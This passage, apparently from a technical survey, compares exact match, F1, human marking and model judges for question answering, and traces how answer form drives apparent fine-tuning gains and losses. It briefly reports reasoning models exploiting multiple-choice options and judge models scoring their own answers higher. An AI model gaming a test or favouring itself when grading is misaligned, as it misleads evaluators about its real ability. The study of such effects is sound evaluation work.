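The twelve held-out datasets in the MRQA competition differ in the source of their text, who wrote the questions, whether the writers had seen the passage, and how the organisers found the answers. EM and F1 therefore have more chances to rank models differently than if only the text source changed.

On the overall ranking, they don't disagree at all. Fisch and colleagues used mean F1 for the official ranking, but they also published EM for each dataset in an appendix. Averaging those EM scores in the same way puts all eleven systems, two of them the organisers' baselines, in exactly the same order. Here are the top four and the organisers' stronger baseline:

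| System | Mean F1 | Mean EM |
|---|---|---|
| D-Net | 72.5 | 60.7 |
| Delphi | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| FT_XLNet | 70.5 | 58.4 |
| HLTC | 69.0 | 56.6 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 61.8 | 48.2 |

On six of the twelve individual datasets, however, the leading system changes with the metric. D-Net, Baidu's ensemble of XLNet and another pretrained model, leads ten datasets by F1 but seven by EM. Of the six datasets that the organisers kept hidden until the end, D-Net leads five by F1 but only one by EM, while Delphi, Apple's entry, leads four by EM.

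Some of these changes are small. On the biology dataset BioProcess, FT_XLNet leads D-Net by 1.3 points of EM, or about three questions. The change is larger on TREC, a set of 1,021 factual questions, where Delphi leads D-Net by 3.2 points of EM but trails it by 1.0 point of F1.

D-Net's overall first place by EM depends heavily on one dataset, ComplexWebQ, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. D-Net scores 67.8 EM on it, compared with Delphi's 55.1. Without ComplexWebQ, D-Net's average lead over Delphi shrinks from 1.2 EM points to 0.1, although it still leads by 1.3 F1 points.

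D-Net's EM on ComplexWebQ looks odd because it is only half a point below its F1 of 68.3. If both figures are right, D-Net's inexact answers had an average F1 of just 0.02, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 for the other ten systems. The EM figure may be a misprint, or D-Net may have behaved unusually on this dataset. If its inexact answers had matched the other systems' average F1, its EM would have been about 62, and it would still have come first overall by EM, by about 0.7 points.

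EM favours different systems on different datasets among the twelve, and averaging the scores cancels out many of these differences. A competition's ranking therefore depends less on the choice between EM and F1 when it averages over many datasets than when it uses only one.

### Newer models on the same tests

Researchers still use both collections of test sets, with much larger models and often with F1 as the main score. In one experiment, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on SQuAD, training one group of layers at a time, and tested it on the shifted sets from 2020 and on translated SQuAD questions. F1 on the new data still followed F1 on SQuAD closely. On a probit scale, 16 of the 22 fitted lines had an R² of at least 0.9. The experiment used only F1, and because it compared training runs of one model, it can't show whether different models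 would keep their order.

*PT-MoE* (2025) reports both metrics for several methods of tuning LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, using six in-distribution and six out-of-distribution datasets from MRQA. Full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, averages 68.4 F1 on the in-distribution datasets and 56.7 on the out-of-distribution ones. These scores are far enough below 100 that inexact answers could affect a ranking.

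*HiVe* (2026) shows why reporting exact match as well as F1 would be useful. It uses a form of prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added vectors, equal here to about 0.007% of the model's parameters, without changing the model's own weights. In the main MRQA comparison, which uses F1, the method beats full fine-tuning by 0.2 points on in-distribution data and by 2.7 on out-of-distribution data. The larger lead might come from getting more answers right or from slightly different answer boundaries. If both methods answered 45% of the out-of-distribution questions exactly, a 5-point difference in the average F1 of their remaining answers would be enough to produce the 2.7-point lead.

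## Are answers that fail exact match wrong or only worded differently?

Many answers that fail exact match (EM) are right. When people reread the answers of twelve question-answering systems, they accepted between 24% and 67% of each system's EM failures. The two highest shares belonged to a prompted model that answered in its own style, so both its wording and its mistakes lowered its EM score. Among the ten fine-tuned systems, the EM ranking was much closer to the human ranking.

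The close agreement between EM and F1 on the newspaper, Reddit and Amazon questions can't show whether answers that fail EM are wrong or only worded differently, because both metrics compare answers with the same reference strings. A better test is to have people or a stronger model regrade the same answers.

Exact match (EM) is likely to favor span-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to copy answers out of a passage. These models learn the usual length of the reference answers, while a prompted or chat-tuned model tends to write a sentence, which scores zero on EM even if the answer is right.

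### Ten fine-tuned systems and one prompted model

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested twelve systems on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without passages. Ten systems searched Wikipedia and used a fine-tuned model to read the results. The other two were OpenAI's InstructGPT, prompted with and without 64 sample questions and answers. The systems gave 1,490 different answers. Two of the researchers marked each answer without knowing which system wrote it, and a third person decided the 13.6% of cases on which they disagreed.

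The table shows both versions of InstructGPT and four of the fine-tuned systems. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the share of inexact answers that people accepted.

| System | EM | F1 | People | Inexact answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 63% |
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 67% |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 43% |
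| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 45% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 39% |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 24% |

InstructGPT with examples in its prompt goes from 19.3 points behind EMDR² under EM to 2.7 points ahead. The lead is only eight questions, so first place is uncertain, but InstructGPT clearly no longer trails by a wide margin.

Kendall's tau between the EM ranking and the human ranking is only 0.23 for all twelve systems. It is 0.66 for the ten fine-tuned systems alone, calculated from the same scores. The F1 ranking agrees more closely with the human ranking, with a tau of 0.37 for all twelve systems and about 0.85 for the ten. F1 therefore ranks systems fairly well only when they answer in the same style.

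Of the 493 answers that exact match rejected but people accepted, about half were only worded differently from the reference. Another 21% answered questions with several right answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly. In 15%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference ("1960" for "July 4, 1960"). The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions and wrong references. For example, the reference for the largest ethnic group in Mexico was "K'iche", but the right answer was "Mestizos".

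Kamalloo and colleagues also ran seven of the systems on an out-of-distribution test, CuratedTREC, which has 444 questions about news articles from the late 1990s. Its reference answers are search patterns that allow some variation in wording. The five fine-tuned systems ranked in the same order under pattern matching, human marking and automatic judges. All seven systems scored below a heavily engineered question-answering program from 2002 under pattern matching, but human marking put both versions of InstructGPT above it, by 1.9 and 2.9 points. But InstructGPT answered from memory without reading the articles, so the test was less clearly out of distribution for it than for the others.

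### Where people only narrow the gap

Reversals are less common when the string metric partly allows for long answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared a fine-tuned system, FiD, with four prompted or chat systems on 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. FiD was scored by EM and the other systems by containment. People then marked all roughly 25,000 answers.

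| System | Natural Questions, string match | Natural Questions, people | TriviaQA, string match | TriviaQA, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

On Natural Questions, the only change in order is that ChatGPT-3.5 overtakes FiD. GPT-3.5 still trails FiD, but by 3.4 points instead of 8.5. On TriviaQA, the order of the five models doesn't change.

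The paper also reports a second set of human scores, in which GPT-3.5 scores higher than FiD on Natural Questions but ChatGPT-3.5 does not. Those figures can't be right, because they put GPT-3.5's human score 19.6 points above its string-match score, even though the human judgments and the string match disagreed on only 15.2% of its answers.

When models answer in a similar style, human marking can nearly erase a lead without reversing it. Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 ratings of whether an answer could replace the SQuAD reference answer. Raters judged that it could in 55% of the pairs that weren't exact matches. Luke, then first on the SQuAD leaderboard, led second-placed XLNet by 1.16 points on exact match but by only 0.09 in the human ratings, which is well within the margin of error. BiDAF, a much weaker model from 2016, stayed last, but its gap to Luke narrowed from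 18.1 points to 13.5.

By the same ratings, about 71% of XLNet's inexact SQuAD answers were acceptable. If the same share of its inexact newspaper answers were acceptable, counting them as correct would raise its score there from 50.9 to about 86 and remove most of its fall. But the share may be quite different, since nobody knows why so many of the newspaper answers failed.

### Prompted models differ in style too

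EM can misjudge answers even when all the models being compared are prompted. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models on about 4,200 questions from four reading datasets, using the same prompt, which asked the models to reason before answering. Two of the researchers labelled 1,288 of the answers by hand. Across the eight models, the average correlation with these labels was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for a language-model judge, Qwen 2.5 72B.

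On Quoref, where the model has to work out who a pronoun or description refers to, Gemma 2 27B beats Qwen 2 72B by 58.6 to 45.5 on exact match (EM) but loses by 80.5 to 87.1 under the LLM judge. The judge is also a Qwen model, but judges from the Llama and Mistral families also put Qwen ahead. Mixtral 8x7B rises from seventh under EM to third under the judge. On DROP, which needs arithmetic, Mixtral has an EM of 0.1 and a judge score of 60.6. An answer such as "Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made" fails EM when the reference is "2".

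Kendall's tau between the EM ranking and the judge's ranking, calculated from the published scores, is 0.50 on Quoref and 0.36 on DROP. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may follow a request for a short answer more reliably. The results still show that the EM penalty depends on how closely a model keeps to the reference style, and this can vary a lot among models not fine-tuned on the dataset.

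### Can a model do the marking?

Bulian and colleagues used their ratings to train BEM (BERT matching), a small classifier meant to replace human raters. It takes the question, the reference and the answer as input, and its judgments matched people's on about 90% of SQuAD pairs. On NQ-Open, which it hadn't trained on, it matched the researchers' own verdicts on 87% of 300 inexact answers.

BEM also depends less than F1 on the number of references. When each question had one reference instead of the full set, the three SQuAD models scored about 7.5 points lower on F1 but only about 4 points lower on BEM. This makes BEM useful when an OOD test has fewer references than the ID test.

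But 90% agreement isn't enough to rank models with similar scores. BEM put Luke 1.03 points ahead of XLNet, nearly the same as Luke's EM lead, which had disappeared in the human ratings. BEM was also trained only on phrases copied from passages, and Bulian and colleagues found that it generally accepts answers with added detail, which a model that writes freely may have invented.

That weakness matters on the NQ-Open answers. The table shows how the three automatic judges in Kamalloo et al. scored the leading systems. Tau measures how closely each judge's ranking of all twelve systems agrees with the human ranking.

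| Scorer | InstructGPT, 64 examples | InstructGPT, no examples | FiD-KD | EMDR² | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.8 | 71.4 | 73.1 | 73.1 | |
| BEM | 59.5 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 0.70 |
| InstructGPT as judge | 67.8 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 68.4 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 68.8 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 0.79 |

All three judges have a far higher tau than EM or F1, but none of them ranks the human raters' winner first, and BEM ranks it joint ninth.

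When its prompt contained no examples, InstructGPT wrote long statements full of supporting detail. Human evaluators rejected 86 of its answers, and 47 of those contained claims that the researchers couldn't trace to any source. When used to grade these 47 answers, InstructGPT accepted 30, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Wang, Cheng and colleagues used the same version of InstructGPT, which they call GPT-3.5, as their judge. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 93.6% of FiD's short answers to Natural Questions but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's long ones. Most of the disagreements over Bing Chat were right answers that GPT-3.5 rejected. Bing Chat ranked first of the five systems when people judged the answers and last when GPT-3.5 did.

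This judge overrated its own answers by 5.7 points in one study and underrated them by 6.7 in the other. Both studies used questions from the same dataset, but their judging prompts differed. When Wang, Cheng and colleagues told the judge to reason step by step, its agreement with people rose to 80.4% for Bing Chat's answers and fell to 90.2% for FiD's. Changing the judging prompt can therefore favour one style of answer over another, just as a string metric can.

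**Changes of judge.** When GPT-4 replaced InstructGPT as the judge, InstructGPT's zero-shot score fell from 77.1 to 68.8 and FiD-KD took first place. Newer judges can differ by even more. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), two judges checked whether answers included specific pieces of important information. They agreed on 82% of the 39,195 items, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored every model 12 to 20 points lower than Qwen3.8 Flash did. If one judge marked the ID test and the other the OOD test, a model could seem to lose or gain that much even if its answers were equally good on both. The gap also varies by up to eight points between models, which is enough to reorder models with close scores. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found smaller average differences between two judge models and recommends using a single fixed judge. An open-weight judge is easier to keep fixed,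 because a provider can update or withdraw a model that it hosts.

A reference answer makes a judge model much more reliable on hard specialist questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that on competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3's verdicts had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.98 with a rule-based checker when it was given the reference, and 0.72 without it. The pattern was similar on graduate-level science and professional questions, where people graded 800 responses. More than 80% of the errors that frontier judges made without a reference were wrong answers marked as correct. With a reference, even Qwen3-4B agreed with human graders almost as closely as two human graders agreed with each other. The human graders also relied on the reference, because few people could check such varied specialist answers unaided.

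A reference helps less when it is unclear how much of it an answer must contain. In Ho and colleagues' study, the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.90 for numbers but only 0.35 for occupations. One question asked what profession two people shared, and the reference was "actor". The judge accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", but the human grader didn't. Judges can also make simple scoring mistakes. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o gave 2.0 points for a law exam question worth at most 1.25 because it marked two parts of the question together.

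Ho and colleagues found little sign that models favour their own answers when they judge with a reference in view. Llama 3.1 8B accepted its own answer when six other judges all rejected it for 5.8% of its inexact answers. The rate was below 1% for three other models.

Adding more judges won't necessarily remove these errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models labelled sentence pairs from MNLI, and all 32 disagreed with the human label on the same 38 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. Some of these items may be hard or badly labelled, but a majority vote can't correct an error that every judge makes.

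Model judges from 2026 generally agree well with people on short answers. In *ListQA* (2026), an open-weight judge matched human labels on 92.8% of 3,313 items from lists written by three models. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol graded four frontier models, including itself. It agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of the answers and ranked the four models in the same order as they did. It scored itself 2.0 points higher than the annotators did, and the other models 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. That difference is too small to prove favouritism, but it could change the ranking of models with close scores.

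High average agreement can hide errors that affect only one model. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and a human who couldn't see its verdicts agreed on 99% of 642 answers. All six disagreements were about Mistral's answers, which tended to state a false claim from the document and then take it back. A few judging errors on every model may not change the ranking, but the same number of errors on one model can move it several places. A check against human judgments should therefore report agreement for each model separately.

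### The first letter and the written answer

Wording can be a problem even with lettered multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to choose a letter. A program that scores the letters by their probability as the first token of the response will record the most probable letter as the answer, even when a chat-tuned model would begin with "Sure" or decline to answer.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared each model's most probable answer letter with the choice in its written response, for six instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, the two differed for 9% to 51% of questions.

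| Model | Letter and text differ | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |

The six models rank in the same order whether they are scored on their written answers or on the first token, but the gaps between them change. Mistral 7B v0.1 leads Llama 2 13B by 4.4 points on written answers and by 11.0 on the first token. That 6.6-point difference would change the ranking of more closely matched models. Models fine-tuned heavily for conversation or safety had the most mismatches between the two methods. Llama 2 7B refused every question in one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, so it scored zero there on its written answers but still earned points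 on the first token.

The first token can also be a valid letter by accident. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token program would record as A. It proposes writing the opening words of the answer for the model, so that the next token is its choice of letter.

Reading the full response is safer than relying on its first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less than first-token choices when the form of the questions changed, except in a Mistral model whose two kinds of answer already matched. But a program then has to extract the choice from the text. On responses to opinion surveys, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that simple string matching identified the chosen option 55% of the time, while a classifier fine-tuned on 1,000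 labelled responses reached 99%.

Extraction models such as *xFinder* (2024) apply the same idea to other tasks with fixed answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) found that fixed extraction rules tend to underrate models and that language-model extractors also make systematic mistakes. Telling models to use a strict format makes extraction easier, but it can limit their reasoning.

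First-token scoring can affect the judges too. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. In 118 of 120 cases, the most probable first token answered the quoted question, so the program was reading its forecast from the wrong place. In the evaluation package OpenCompass, 27 of the 131 configurations for language-model graders also quote a lettered question and take the first "A" or "B" in the judge's response as its verdict. Guo and colleagues suggest checking how much probability falls on the permitted answers before trusting the score.

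Even when answers are extracted perfectly, the model still sees the options in the prompt. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compared 17 models with and without the options, on questions specific enough to answer without them. Several models changed rank significantly. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro when they had to write the answer, and some of OpenAI's chat models rose. The new rankings stayed much the same with three different judges, although the researchers didn't test whether a model could get credit for vague or multiple answers. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, which tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, found that reasoning models were especially good at using the options to reach an answer.

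Fine-tuning can make this worse. In the answer-matching study, Qwen3-4B picked the right option on 41% of held-back items after being fine-tuned on the options of MMLU-Pro questions without the questions, up from 23% before fine-tuning. Guessing would give 10%. A fine-tuned model can therefore gain on a multiple-choice test by learning what right options tend to look like, and that gain would disappear if it had to write the answer.

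## How much of a gain or loss from fine-tuning is a change in the form of the answer?

A change in the form of the answer can account for nearly all of a gain or loss, or hardly any of it. In one multilingual model, reinforcement learning raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by about 35 points, and 95% of that rise was associated with the model putting its final answer in a box more often. The same training lowered the model's F1 on questions in Indian languages by 19 points, and a more lenient regrade recovered almost none of that loss. Answer form also matters in the dispute over whether supervised fine-tuning generalises worse than reinforcement learning, because some of the tests used as evidence changed the words models had to answer with.

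### One model and its successors

Both results come from *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026), which followed a 30-billion-parameter model through several rounds of training. The model covers English and eight Indic languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 15 million examples, 64% of them in English. The researchers then trained this supervised checkpoint (a saved version of the model) further in several ways.

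| Checkpoint | Starts from | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Supervised | Reinforcement learning on mathematics, structured outputs, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions |
| Indic | Supervised | Reinforcement learning with added Indic instruction-following tasks and a reward for answering in the right script |
| Judge-trained | Released or Indic | Reinforcement learning with rewards from a judge model that compares responses |
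| Distilled | Judge-trained, from Indic | Imitation of the Indic checkpoint's next-token probabilities, with no task reward |

The rewards used to train the released checkpoint did not depend on the language, script or length of the answer. On the structured-output and workplace tasks, the model could earn full reward with data fields and English function names, without writing a sentence in any Indic language.

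### What the MATH gain consists of

The released checkpoint scores 84.8 on MATH and the supervised checkpoint scores 48.7, a gain of 36.07 points. These scores are averages across seven subject areas. Pooling all 5,000 problems instead gives a gain of 34.80 points, which Raj and colleagues broke down into parts.

| | Supervised | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a boxed answer | 55.2% | 91.6% |
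| Accuracy of boxed answers | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy of responses without a box | 1.5% | 11.4% |

Let b be the share of responses with a box, p the accuracy of those responses, and u the accuracy of the rest. The score is then

score = b × p + (1 − b) × u

which comes to about 51 before reinforcement learning and 86 after it. The difference splits into three parts:

- more boxes at the old accuracy: (0.916 − 0.552) × 91.1, or about 33 points
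- more accurate boxed answers: 0.916 × (92.6 − 91.1), or about 1.4 points
- more credit for responses without a box: about 0.3 points

With unrounded figures, the first part is 33.13 points, or 95.2% of the gain. The split depends slightly on the order of the steps, since one could instead multiply the extra boxes by the new accuracy, but the two accuracies are so close that this would hardly change the split.

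It is unknown how many problems the supervised checkpoint really solved, because nearly all of its unboxed responses scored zero and nobody regraded them. If each checkpoint's unboxed responses were right as often as its boxed ones, the true gain would be about 1.5 points. If the unboxed responses were as bad as their scores, because the model lost track of the problem or never reached an answer, the gain would be the full 34.8 points. The two sets of boxed answers also cover different problems, so their similar accuracies don't prove that the model's ability stayed the same. Counting boxes in the model's reasoning as well as in its final response also changes the supervised checkpoint's boxed accuracy by nearly five points.

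Another result from the study suggests that the supervised checkpoint was better at mathematics than its MATH score implies. It scored 72.9% on AIME 2025, a competition with generally harder problems, and reinforcement learning raised that score by only 1.5 points. A model that solves nearly three quarters of AIME problems should solve more than half of MATH. This evidence is indirect, and the two tests may extract answers differently, but it favors a small true gain over a large one. Lyu's rescoring of ARC-Challenge is firmer evidence because it used the same stored responses. About a third of the apparent gain remained after rescoring.

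### Losses outside the reward

The measured effect of the same reinforcement learning on question answering differs greatly between exact match (EM) and F1. None of the training tasks rewarded the model for copying an answer out of a passage. XQuAD contains SQuAD questions translated into other languages, and IndicQA and XorQA are question-answering sets with Indic answers. The last column of the table, m, is the average F1 of the answers that are not exact matches, calculated from the published scores.

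| Test set | EM | F1 | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD-English | 47.0 → 63.7 | 67.2 → 78.9 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| XorQA-Indic | 6.7 → 35.2 | 16.2 → 44.1 | 0.10 → 0.14 |
| IndicQA | 12.8 → 12.2 | 26.4 → 17.7 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| XQuAD-Indic | 18.8 → 12.9 | 36.5 → 17.2 | 0.22 → 0.05 |

On IndicQA, the model lost 0.55 points of EM and 8.64 of F1. Someone looking only at EM would see almost no change, although F1 fell by a third. On XQuAD-Indic, the model lost 5.98 points of EM and 19.32 of F1. In both cases m fell sharply, so most of the loss was in answers that had earned partial credit, which EM counts as zero both before and after fine-tuning.

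Part of the explanation is that the share of the model's XQuAD-Indic answers written in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. An English answer usually shares no words with a reference answer in Hindi or Tamil, so its F1 is zero.

Raj and colleagues checked whether the model scored lower only because it put correct answers inside longer sentences. They regraded the answers with a rule that allows surrounding text, and the average F1 changed by at most 0.24 points. The released checkpoint's median answer was only 14 characters long, so there was little surrounding text to allow for. The wording of the answers therefore does not explain the loss on XQuAD-Indic, though it may explain much of the gain on MATH.

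The model may still have been able to find the answers. A scoring rule that tolerates prose still compares words, so it would presumably reject a correct English answer to a Hindi question. A bilingual judge might accept many such answers, particularly since the same checkpoint improved on XQuAD-English. But a person who asks in Hindi probably wants an answer in Hindi, so answering in English is a failure even when the answer is correct.

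The rewards may have encouraged the switch. When the model answered the same prompt in both scripts, the Latin-script answers received 0.168 more reward on average. Nearly all of that difference came from the structured-output and workplace tasks. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the answers could also have differed in quality, and the difference falls to 0.066 if very short answers are included.

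The Indic checkpoint did much better on XQuAD-Indic, with 32.0 EM and 50.4 F1. But it scored 13.9 points lower than the released checkpoint on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with up to ten options, and 13.1 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Its training changed the tasks, the rewards and several settings at once, so the results don't show whether the script reward caused the recovery.

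### When EM and F1 point in opposite directions

Later rounds of training produced answers of very different lengths, and the two metrics then disagreed about which checkpoint was better. These are the XQuAD-Indic scores:

| Checkpoint | EM rule | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Strict | 12.65 | 17.17 |
| Judge-trained, from released | Permissive | 8.49 | 22.79 |
| Indic | Strict | 32.00 | 50.44 |
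| Judge-trained, from Indic | Permissive | 1.91 | 17.67 |
| Distilled | Permissive | 33.52 | 47.13 |

(The released checkpoint's scores differ slightly from those in the previous table because they come from a separate scoring run.)

Training the released checkpoint with the judge raised F1 by 5.6 points and lowered exact match (EM) by 4.2. The median answer grew from 14 characters to 83. Longer answers can contain more of the reference's words but match it exactly less often. However, the extra rewards in this run also favored the prompt's script, which may have helped raise F1 too.

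The table has a second column because the evaluation program changed during the study. Until late August 2026, the program counted an answer as an exact match (EM) only if it equaled the reference. After that, it counted any answer that contained the reference (a containment match) but still labeled the result EM. Some checkpoints were scored with the old version and others with the new one.

Raj and colleagues rescored the supervised and released checkpoints under the strict rule to compare them. For comparisons that still mixed the two rules, they relied on F1, which the rule change didn't affect. They also note that the permissive rule raises the later checkpoints' EM scores, so any EM loss measured across the change is, if anything, too small. The disagreement over the judge-trained checkpoint would therefore remain under a strict rule, which could only lower its score of 8.49.

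The distilled checkpoint leads the Indic checkpoint by 1.5 points of EM and trails it by 3.3 points of F1. The EM lead may come entirely from the permissive EM rule, so the researchers don't count it as a gain. Ranking the two checkpoints by EM alone would put the wrong one first. The relation between EM, F1 and m also no longer holds under the permissive rule, because an answer can count as exact and still have an F1 below 1.

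Judge training did the most harm to the Indic checkpoint, whose F1 fell from 50.4 to 17.7, even though the judge read every answer in full. The checkpoint's scores for following instructions about Indic passages rose by a few points in the same run. One possible reason is that a judge of helpfulness scores elaborate answers higher than short copied phrases, but the researchers didn't measure this. They ran the main branches with only one random seed, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

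Tool use is a clearer example of a lost convention. One benchmark expects several independent tool calls in a single message, but the Indic checkpoint usually made only one, so its scores on those items fell close to zero. Its training environment had alternated single calls with replies. When the researchers gave it a second turn, it supplied the missing call in 95 of 96 cases. The model could still make the calls with an extra exchange, but the benchmark gave no credit for calls made one at a time.

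### Teaching the format before the test

A model that fails because it doesn't know the expected form of an answer can be taught that form first. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, tried this with OLMo-1B, a small pretrained model that had trouble answering with a letter. They fine-tuned it on 32,000 lettered multiple-choice examples from SciQ (science questions), SWAG (choosing how a described scene continues) or a mixture of the two. They then gave it other multiple-choice tests, including CopyColors, a synthetic test meant to measure only whether a model can follow the format.

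| Method | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | PIQA | CopyColors, 4 options | CopyColors, 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| Letters, no tuning | 24.7 | 24.6 | 51.6 | 31.0 | 9.0 |
| Full text of options, no tuning | 46.1 | 39.8 | 73.4 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Letters, tuned on SciQ | 58.3 | 33.5 | 52.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Letters, tuned on SWAG | 35.3 | 52.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 15.0 |
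| Letters, tuned on both | 57.9 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 100.0 | 85.0 |

Without fine-tuning, the model did hardly better than guessing on any of these tests when it answered with a letter. Its CopyColors scores show that the letters were the problem, since it got 97% when the program compared the full text of the options instead. Adding three worked examples to the prompt didn't help, and the model scored 22% on the four-option version with them.

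The form of the answer affects any comparison between a fine-tuned model and its untuned parent. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, tuning on both datasets appears to add 33 points if both versions answer with letters. If the untuned model is instead scored with the full-text method, the gain is 12 points. Neither figure is simply right, but most of the 33-point gain reflects the model learning to answer with a letter rather than better out-of-distribution reasoning.

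Bunn and colleagues also used the method to compare ten checkpoints from the same pretraining run. On ARC-Easy and a test of social reasoning, only the scores after format tuning rose steadily during pretraining. The other methods gave flat or erratic scores, so they were a poor guide to which checkpoint was better.

Format tuning teaches more than format, though. SciQ and SWAG both use four lettered options, but the model tuned on SciQ leads by 23 points on ARC-Easy and trails by 19 on HellaSwag, which resembles SWAG, so the ranking depends on which tuning data the test resembles. Accuracy also kept rising up to the largest number of SWAG examples tried, about 50,000, which seems like more than a model would need just to learn the answer format. On PIQA, which has two options per question, the untuned model scored 11 points higher with the full-text method than the tuned one did with letters.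 Tuning every model on the same examples before a test makes the comparison fairer, but the choice of examples can still favor some models over others.

### The dispute over supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The best-known claim about fine-tuning and out-of-distribution accuracy is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task. On each task, both methods started from the same checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some SFT, and used equal amounts of computation.

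In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt includes this rule. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows directions through a city. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast" and is tested with relative ones such as "slightly right". Each task has a text version and an image version.

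| Test with changed rules | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The GeneralPoints scores are the percentage of games solved, and the V-IRL scores are the percentage of correct steps. RL raised all four scores and SFT lowered them. By far the largest fall, from 80.8 to 1.3, is on a test where every permitted answer is a new word. A model that still writes "northeast" when the prompt allows only "left" or "slightly right" scores zero even if northeast is the correct direction, so the score doesn't show whether the model navigated wrongly or only used the wrong words.

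Answer form also affected the RL results. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial supervised stage, RL on the text version of GeneralPoints failed completely, because the untuned model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. RL also couldn't correct a checkpoint that had overfit to the old card values after too much supervised training.

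But unfamiliar answer words can't explain everything in the paper. In a second pair of tests, the rules stayed the same and only the images changed. The model trained on black cards and was tested on red ones, or trained in New York and was tested in other cities. RL raised the card score from 23.6 to 41.2 and the navigation score from 16.7 to 77.8, while SFT lowered them to 13.7 and 11.1. The card result is harder to interpret because SFT also did badly in distribution on the image version of the game, but the navigation result doesn't have this problem.

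### Scoring the answers by the old rule

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether supervised models had forgotten the task or were only still using its old vocabulary. They used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the models trained with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt told them to write 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead. A "fake" version used the same changed prompt, but the program accepted only the old words.

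The table shows success rates for supervised models trained on answers without reasoning. For GeneralPoints, the new rule is that all face cards count as 5.

| Model and task | In distribution | Changed prompt, new rule | Changed prompt, old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
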